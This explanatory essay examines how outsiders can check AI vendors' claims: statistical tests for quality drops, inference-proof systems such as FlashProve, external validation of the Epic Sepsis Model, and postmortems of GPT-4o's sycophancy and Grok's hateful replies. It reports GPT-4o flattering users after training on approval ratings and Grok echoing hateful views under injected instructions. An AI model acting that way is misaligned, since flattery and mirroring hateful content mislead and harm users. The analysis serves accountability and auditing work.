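Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs, because the size of the fall is squared. The fall in the third row is roughly the size of the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually traced to a line in Claude Code's system prompt. A vendor looking for a fall of that size with 100 runs before and 100 after would have only about an 8% chance of finding a significant difference.

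The last row resembles the early days of the routing fault in Sonnet 4, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Few operators could have found the fault from their pass rates. A vendor with millions of requests a day has enough traffic to detect it, but customers' conversations aren't marked as passes or failures, so the vendor needs a way to score the answers.

An operator needs far fewer runs if it knows which sessions are affected. If all the bad answers come from one platform or one type of session, the fall there is 20 points, and 80 runs in each period are enough to detect it. Some sessions will look bad by chance, so the operator should test the ones it picks with new runs rather than count the failures that led it to pick them as proof.

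The formula also assumes independent runs, and sticky routing breaks that assumption. If the operator makes ten runs in each session and results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many runs, or about 5,600 instead of 2,900. Running 50 prompts 58 times each also gives 2,900 runs, but the results apply only to those 50 prompts.

Frequent checks produce false alarms. An operator that tests every week at the 5% significance level should expect two or three a year from an unchanged model. Repeating the test after each alarm rules out most of them and is far less trouble than wrongly accusing the vendor.

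### Checks that need the vendor's help

All these difficulties arise because the operator has to infer which model the vendor ran. If the vendor could prove which model produced any particular answer, and had to do so whenever the operator asked, a single failed proof would be enough to expose a substitution. If the vendor used a cheaper model on 1% of requests, an operator that challenged 300 requests at random would catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This calculation holds only if the vendor does not know in advance which requests the operator will challenge.

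Someone who holds the model's weights can check a response by running the request again and comparing the results. This usually takes less computation than the original run because the answer is already known and the model can process all its tokens together. To deal with random sampling, *DiFR* uses a shared seed, the number that determines the random draws, so if the provider is honest, the rerun should differ only through rounding. *TOPLOC* describes a system that records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it generates text, so that another provider can check them later. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems has developed CommitLLM with the company LambdaClass. This protocol requires the provider to commit to a record of the calculation that an auditor can check, and the model can still run on ordinary graphics chips (GPUs).

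Recomputation suits open models, since anyone can download the weights. For a closed model, the vendor would have to trust an auditor with its weights, which are a valuable trade secret. If the vendor reruns the computation itself, the operator still has to rely on the vendor's word.

Another method is attestation, in which a specialised chip measures the software loaded on a server and signs the result, and the customer compares this with a published value. Anthropic has described such a design, called Confidential Inference, intended mainly to protect its weights and its users' data. Attestation could also show which model a server had loaded, if the measurement included the weights. The customer would have to trust the chip's maker, and somebody would have to check that the approved software did what the vendor claimed.

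A cryptographic proof needs neither an auditor with the weights nor a trusted chip, but such proofs have been slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, 2026) reports that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, so it proposes lighter proofs. Speakers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* described rapid progress over the previous two years, which made real-time proofs for the largest models look increasingly plausible.

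### FlashProve

Anthropic published a system of this kind, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) explains that the company's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. It works in three steps:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the model's weights that reveals nothing about them.
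2. After answering a request, the vendor generates a proof that the committed weights produced this answer from this prompt.
3. The customer checks the proof using the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If a different model wrote the answer, or someone altered it on the way, the check fails.

This is stronger than a signed response, which proves only what the vendor said it had run.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Committing to the weights took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers some 16 million requests. One H100 GPU could then process about 110 tokens a second, so a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the maximum length, would take around nine seconds. An earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic's technical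 report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

A customer can check a proof without a GPU, in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads or 21 seconds on one thread. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, so a business that kept proofs for 1,000 requests a day would store about 19 gigabytes daily, far more than the text of the requests and responses.

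The vendor needs much more computing time. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Vendors are unlikely to prove every request, but spot checks on one request in a thousand would add only about 7% to 9% to GPU time.

The more serious problem is that FlashProve proves a different calculation from the one vendors normally run. It covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks tokens by a fixed rule, while commercial services round fractions and sample at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest vendor would therefore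 fail an exact check unless it served the whole-number version. Passing a looser check that accepts some mismatches would prove less.

The limit of 1,024 tokens would exclude most of the conversations in the Claude disputes, where a coding session can run to hundreds of turns. The model must also be a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token. Infobae adds that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version.

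The software is also not fully verified. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer, and wrote a slow verifier in it. The fast verifier that customers would use has agreed with the slow one on every test, but has no such guarantee. Anthropic also does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe exactly the same system. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, calls the work "intermediate progress", which seems right. The code is public, but Ticong found no plan to use it in Claude.

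### What a valid proof leaves open

If Anthropic had been able to provide a proof with every Claude response in 2025 and 2026, the faulty token selection of August 2025 should have failed the check, because the serving stack sometimes discarded the token that the model's weights had made most probable. Customers could then have found the fault without measuring the quality of responses.

The caching bug of 2026 would probably have passed this check, because the model correctly processed the shortened requests that Claude Code sent it. The proof would cover only the input that reached the model, after the harness had shortened it. A customer could have found the bug by comparing that input with the full conversation, but only if both were available. In a finished product with a hidden system prompt, the customer doesn't have the complete input, so it couldn't run the check on its own.

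Claude Code's lower default effort would also have passed such a proof, if the effort setting was part of the input, because the correct weights were running with the setting Claude Code had sent. OpenAI's goblin case would have passed too, because the proof would have confirmed only that the weights were the intended ones.

With a commitment, the retailer could immediately check whether the alias had moved to another model by comparing Tuesday's fingerprint with Monday's. If they differed, the vendor could no longer claim that the model was the same. But the refusals might still have come from a colleague's edit to the returns policy on Monday evening, so the retailer would still have to replay its fifty old requests on both versions.

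## Hospitals check a sepsis model against their own patients

Proving which model ran does not show how well it works. Most operators find that hard to measure because they rarely learn which answers were right. But hospitals usually learn which patients became ill, and in 2021 researchers at one hospital used its records to check a vendor's accuracy claims.

The product was the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. According to *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), it occurs in nearly a million American hospital stays a year, and 12.5% to 15% of these patients die in hospital. Early treatment improves the odds of survival, so hospitals want a warning. Epic Systems sells electronic record software that covers 54% of American patients, according to a figure from its chief executive in the University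 of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic released the model in 2018. It runs inside the record software and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk of sepsis. The inputs include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Epic set the weights using data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

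Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports Epic's count of 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals. Customers could read Epic's documents on the model's accuracy, but the Michigan researchers believed no independent team had validated it before they did.

### About one alert in eight was correct

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

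Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, calculated an AUC of 0.63 from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance criteria, or if it had a relevant diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. With 2,552 septic stays, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was 0.62 to 0.64, so chance variation in the sample can't explain the gap.

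At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the septic ones. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Three common measures come straight from this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of septic stays that the model flagged: 843 ÷ 2,552, or 33%.
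- Specificity is the share of other stays that it left alone: 29,775 ÷ 35,903, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were correct: 843 ÷ 6,971, or 12%, which is about one in eight.

The model raised alerts in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, a specificity of 83%. Because there were 14 stays without sepsis for every stay with it, false alarms far outnumbered correct alerts. An alert raised a patient's chance of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4%.

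A correct alert is also of little use if the patient is already getting treatment. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts overall. An Epic spokesperson used the same number to defend the model, telling TechTarget that it "would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed". Whether 183 patients justify nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much time each alert takes and whether staff start to ignore them.

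### Epic's explanation of the gap

In TechTarget and in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers' test set-up was hypothetical, their threshold was too low, and they had left out the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently.

The alert threshold explains the least. A low threshold produces more false alarms, but the AUC is calculated across all thresholds, so it would have been 0.63 wherever the hospital set the alert. Raising the threshold could not have caught more septic patients, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a Michigan Medicine committee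 had chosen 6 for its live alerts. The 2021 study was hypothetical in one sense, because it excluded hospital stays that were eligible for live alerts. This made it a cleaner test, since staff could not have been reacting to the alerts it counted.

The definition of sepsis matters much more. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said in the University of Michigan statement, and he called Epic's use of billing codes imprecise. Cull and colleagues later used diagnosis codes to define sepsis and obtained an AUC of 0.83 for the original model, the top of Epic's range. But they studied different patients, so the definition may not fully explain the difference in results.

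In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) used the same patients and scores but changed the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under an international one called Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under one based on the rules for US hospital quality reports. This spread of 0.09 is roughly half the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures, or more, depending on which end of Epic's range is used. Dutta and colleagues tested a later version of the model, so the original's spread could be different.

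Differences between patients probably account for some of the gap too. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes an earlier study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

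Local tuning is the hardest part of Epic's reply to judge. The original model had fixed weights. If tuning meant choosing a threshold and deciding who responds to an alert, it could have made the alerts more useful but could not have raised the AUC. The later version lets hospitals refit the model to their own patients, and it performs better. But Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and all four health systems had tuned the new version before the comparison. To find out how much the tuning contributed, someone would have to run the new version untuned on the same patients.

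Epic also cited patient outcomes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's claim that, in a sample of 11,500 patients, the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic pointed to MetroHealth in Cleveland, where outcomes improved after doctors and pharmacists followed an agreed response to each alert. Even a mediocre model can help if staff respond well, but it is hard to know how much of an improvement is due to the model, because an alert system also makes staff think about sepsis more. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem about Cull's study, which found 44% lower odds of death after the alerts began. Staff who were more aware of sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate without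 preventing any deaths.

### Was the model following the doctors?

Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. Kamran and colleagues tested this claim on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. In 85% of the septic stays, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show when organs are short of oxygen) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers treated such an order as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis, and recalculated the model's accuracy with three different cut-off times.

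| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Timing alone can therefore change the AUC by more than the gap between Epic's and Michigan's figures. A vendor could truthfully report 0.87 for this model by including scores that came too late to help. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct and 4.9% of all stays involved sepsis, so the alerts were about as accurate as picking patients at random.

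A small study of an emergency department supports the same conclusion. According to Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022), doctors ordered antibiotics for patients with sepsis a median of five minutes before the score reached 6. Only 21 patients met the study's strictest definition of sepsis.

The university's headline was that the tool "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions". The original model does use antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who prescribed them would raise the score. But the model could also do worse early in a stay because it has less information. At the time of the first order, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

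To separate the two, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off to the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So around 0.09 of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model also occurred in a model without access to orders. The other 0.06 is decent but indirect evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' orders, and the paper offers the role of antibiotics only as a hypothesis.

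Rescoring the patients with antibiotics removed from their records (an ablation) would be more direct. Anyone who has a logistic regression's weights can do this easily, but this model was proprietary. Michigan had the scores, order times and final diagnoses, which were enough to show that the model was inaccurate on its patients but not which inputs were responsible.

### When the patients change

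In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses were getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found the same surge elsewhere. From the third week before the first Covid-19 case to the third week after it, the daily number of patients in these hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363.

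Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the absent patients would have had an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only from 9% to 14%, but it rose to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than before, or whose Covid-19 symptoms triggered alerts by resembling sepsis. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the surge doesn't show that the model had become less accurate.

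A changed population is a hard explanation for an operator to check, because there may be no fault to find. The retailer's assistant might refuse more refunds in January because more people were returning gifts without a receipt. Rerunning old cases gives a clearer answer for the sepsis model than for a language model, because a logistic regression with fixed weights always gives the same score for the same inputs. If a hospital rescored its February patients in April and any score differed, something in the software had changed. If every score matched, the cause would have to be in the new patients or in how staff recorded their data.

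### The revised model

The 2021 figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced, though not everywhere. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition and can be trained on a hospital's own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

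Outside researchers continued to test the original model in the meantime. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in these tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, although the lowest figure comes from Kamran's strictest cut-off. Wong and colleagues (2026) list *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), a study of two county emergency departments, among those that found the model performed poorly.

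Version 2 is clearly better. Across 227,091 encounters at the four health systems, it had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the original at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the vendor's claim held up. (The paper's source for them is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees.)

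Dutta and colleagues also found that version 2 did about as well as Epic had reported, with an AUC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham in Boston. They write that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results are mixed. Under Sepsis-3, counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture made no difference, but counting only those from before the first lactate test cut the AUC to 0.75. That same lactate cutoff improved another measure, which gives more weight to the accuracy of the alerts, so it isn't obvious which result a hospital should believe.

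False alarms remain common. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, only 13% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That is almost the same share as in 2021, although the model now caught many more of the cases. The 60% leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice because the model is unreliable for them. They made up 30% of septic patients at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all septic patients there.

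### Testing before anyone relies on it

The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model on its own patients first, but note that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so.

Mass General Brigham tested version 2 before staff received any alerts. It trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. It would also have flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one alert in nine would have been correct.

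A silent test also keeps alerts from influencing the results. Once alerts are live, a doctor may respond to one by ordering a blood culture and antibiotics. Under Sepsis-3, those orders help determine whether the patient counts as a case, so an alert can make its own prediction appear correct. The four health systems in the 2026 comparison were already using live alerts, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, though sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and could not switch them off.

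## GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's political replies

Michigan could check Epic's claims because it had both the scores and the diagnoses. In two public disputes in 2025, outsiders had only the chatbots' answers, while the companies held the evidence that could have established the cause. OpenAI explained why GPT-4o had begun to flatter its users, and xAI explained why Grok had brought up "white genocide" in May and praised Hitler in July.

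### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The model became sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as pursuing human approval single-mindedly. According to OpenAI, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

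In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the main cause was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and compared its longer follow-up of 2 May to a good postmortem of an outage.

According to the longer post, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (the details ChatGPT keeps about a user). OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen flattery in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

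These accounts are compatible, but they give different impressions of the ratings. OpenAI's first post presented them as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so a reader might have thought that OpenAI had only given an existing training signal too much weight. The later post revealed that the update had added the ratings as a new signal.

OpenAI was most candid about its own checks. Its standard evaluations had looked good, as had an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the test liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

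The A/B test was a poor way to catch this fault. One of its measures was the share of thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so a model that won approval through flattery would have passed.

### Why the rollback didn't identify the cause

Users with saved conversations could check the behaviour by asking the same questions again and comparing the answers. The flattery began with the update and ended with the rollback, so the update probably caused it. Restoring the update to see whether the flattery returned would have been a stronger test, but only OpenAI could do that after the rollback.

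The date of a retest mattered because a user who tried again on Monday morning could have been using the faulty model with a new system prompt. If the answers had improved because of the prompt, the user might have credited the rollback instead.

The rollback compared a model that had every change with one that had none. Suppose, as a simplification, that training chooses between an honest answer and a flattering one by adding up points. The old signals favour the honest answer by 4 points, while the ratings signal and one other change favour the flattering one. The ratings signal might contribute 3 points and the other change 2, or the ratings signal might contribute 5 and the other change none.

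| Model | Winner if the pulls are 3 and 2 | Winner if the pulls are 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both changes (the update) | Flattering, by 1 | Flattering, by 1 |
| Ratings signal only | Honest, by 1 | Flattering, by 1 |
| Other change only | Honest, by 2 | Honest, by 4 |
| Neither (after the rollback) | Honest, by 4 | Honest, by 4 |

The public saw only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in both cases. The "ratings signal only" row would distinguish the two cases. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but this doesn't help much in deciding between them, because its tests weren't measuring flattery.

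OpenAI was much better placed to find out. It tests many adjustments separately before combining them, so it may still have had models with only one of the changes. Testing those models for flattery would have taken much less computing than training more. Its post doesn't report such a comparison, or a test of a model retrained without the ratings signal, which researchers who control training can run.

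OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Neither remedy depends on which change caused the flattery, because a flattering model had passed every test that OpenAI used to decide on a release.

### An unauthorised edit in May

xAI gave a shorter explanation for Grok's remarks about South Africa. IT-Online quotes its statement that an unauthorised change to the prompt "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review, to set up a team that would watch for bad answers around the clock, and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

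Before xAI's statement, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, had raised the possibility that a system prompt was responsible for Grok's replies, telling 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions. He said that if this was the cause, xAI had not tested the change enough. He also described other ways Grok could have gone wrong, so his comments make xAI's explanation more plausible but don't confirm it.

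"Unauthorised" could mean anything from a well-meant shortcut to deliberate sabotage. In an earlier post, since deleted, xAI's Igor Babuschkin had described an employee who made a prompt change "they thought would help" without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI published too little about the May edit for outsiders to know which it was, and therefore whether it called for a better approval process or an investigation of the person responsible.

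Grok had also questioned the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust at around the same time, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the edit was responsible. In July, however, sixteen members of Congress wrote that xAI had blamed that comment on an unauthorised modification. In their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), they asked what new checks the company had introduced after May.

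### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July, Elon Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The members of Congress wrote that it had also repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

This time xAI's explanation was detailed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated some code that prepared posts before they reached the model. The update accidentally added a set of old instructions to the prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched off the account's replies the next afternoon. Willison (2025) quotes its claim to have run "multiple ablations and experiments", which traced the behaviour to three of the instructions:

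- One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.
- Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- A third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines had made Grok go along with whatever views were already in a conversation, including hateful ones. An ablation is the right way to test that, but xAI published no results. It could have replayed a hundred of the conversations with each line removed in turn and counted the hateful replies. As it is, outsiders can't tell whether removing one line stopped all of them or a few, or whether the lines did harm only in combination.

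Some parts of the account were easier to check. X shows when each post appeared, so anyone could look for antisemitic replies posted before 11 p.m. on 7 July, which the faulty update couldn't explain. The members of Congress said only that the posts appeared in the days after 4 July. KEYT reported that Grok was still available in a private tab, and xAI said that the fault had affected no other service. In early reports, users also said that the private version was behaving normally. If both versions used the same weights, something outside the model must have set off the public replies.

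That doesn't rule out the weights as a cause, because a tendency learned in training might have needed those instructions to bring it out. Musk's own comments gave some support to each explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, he wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the official account well. On 12 July, xAI called the fault "independent of the underlying language model". But the same day, in a post that Maginative reprinted, Musk complained that after hours of work on the system prompt there was still "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have been talking about Grok's politics in general. Both statements may also be true, if the code update triggered the behaviour and training was the reason the update had such an effect.

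Several outsiders also thought training had played a part. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to both Grok's instructions and the material it draws on. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, suggested a badly phrased prompt and new training data, and added that Grok might have been imitating Musk. None of these suggestions came with a test. One possible test would be to give another company's model xAI's three lines and the same conversations. If that model refused to join in, the lines alone would not be enough to explain Grok's replies.

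### What the published prompts allowed others to test

Most early suspicion fell on a different instruction, which xAI had published. Czopek writes that over the weekend of 4 July the company told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed this line on 8 July. The line isn't among the three instructions that xAI later blamed. xAI also stopped the account's replies on 8 July, so we can't tell from when the outburst ended whether the published line had contributed to it.

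In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending the politically correct but didn't find it. This is consistent with xAI's description of the instructions as outdated, since it may have stopped using them before it began publishing prompts in May. But it means that, on xAI's own account, the prompt in use for 16 hours differed from the one published on GitHub, and nobody could have discovered this by reading the published version.

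Willison blamed the company's practice of updating the public copy by hand and recommended automating it. Automation would help with ordinary edits, but in this case the extra text came from code outside the prompt file, so an automatic copy of the file could have missed it too. To include such text, the company would have to copy the finished prompt just before it reached the model.

The review process that xAI promised in May might have had the same gap. It was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without permission, but the July instructions arrived through a software update.

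Asking the model for its prompt isn't a reliable alternative. A user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's next model, refused to reveal its instructions. Willison at first thought this was a deliberate restriction, then learned that it might be a display bug. He also learned that a prompt another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found through a web search.

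Most companies did not publish their prompts. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded no system prompt transparency from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their leading systems. A public prompt lets anyone see what a company changed and run a model with and without a particular line. For example, *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, used Grok 4's original prompt and a copy edited to reflect a conservative Christian worldview.

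Fortune (2025) reported that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions. xAI explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions and looked for its maker's. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler", so July's first scandal helped cause another. Willison (2025) found the corresponding system prompt edit on GitHub, which included a new instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. An outsider who can set the model's system prompt could remove that instruction and count how often Grok searches for Musk's opinions.

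A similar test of the 8 July replies would be harder. xAI published the outdated instructions, so a researcher could add them to the prompt and replay the conversations. But X was removing offensive posts, some users' messages may have contained invisible instructions, and the researcher would need the same version of the model and the same search results. Nobody seems to have published such a reproduction. Even a successful one would show only that these instructions could produce the replies, not who had updated the code or what in the training had made the model respond as it did.

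*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had a simulated user say that history judges the Nazis too harshly, then pressed six systems, including a later version of Grok, for their views. Grok's answers scored 10, the strongest condemnation, on every turn, and were no softer than its answers to a neutral user. This is good evidence that the audited version didn't simply mirror its user on this topic, but it is little evidence of how Grok behaves on its public account, where it reads other people's posts before replying.

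In March 2026, X was urgently investigating new racist replies from that account to users' prompts, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The cause may have been different from the one in July 2025. Still, xAI had said in 2025 that it had rebuilt "the entire system to prevent further abuse", and the rebuild did not prevent these replies.

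### The goblins had numbers

In 2026, OpenAI also blamed training for its models' habit of mentioning goblins, but it gave figures that readers could use to check the explanation. The Nerdy personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions from a tiny share of the responses. If OpenAI retired it and those responses then mentioned goblins only as often as the others did, total mentions should fall to about a third of their previous level. A much smaller fall would count against the explanation. OpenAI published a chart in which mentions by one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, drop after the company retired the personality in March. But the shares cover all of ChatGPT, so they can't be compared directly with the chart.

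OpenAI also explained how the habit could spread beyond that personality. The reward favoured playful answers, and some of these happened to mention creatures. OpenAI then reused answers written by its models as examples in later training, which taught the habit again. When it searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

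The return of goblin mentions in GPT-5.5 supports this account. OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality, so the personality's prompt can't have caused them. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If its diagnosis is right, a model trained entirely after those changes should rarely mention goblins, even without an instruction to avoid them. Any user can check this by counting the mentions.

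These figures still come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't recalculate the shares or inspect the reward. OpenAI also published them under some pressure. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes a Wired report, published the day before OpenAI's post, about the instruction that banned goblins from Codex.

### Detail and evidence

| Case | How specific was the explanation? | What did the company release? | What happened later? |
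|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Several training changes, with no estimate of each one's effect | A description of its training and tests, but no measurements | The rollback worked; the mixture of causes remains untested |
| Grok, May 2025 | A prompt edit, with a time but no name | A promise to publish prompts, but not the full edit | Old instructions reached Grok by another route in July |
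| Grok, 8 July 2025 | A code update, a 16-hour period and three quoted lines | The instructions, but no ablation results | New racist replies in March 2026 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Web searches set off by certain questions | The edited prompt | Outsiders can test the edit |
| Goblins, 2026 | One reward signal and a way for the habit to spread | Usage shares and results from a reward audit | The return in GPT-5.5 fits the explanation |

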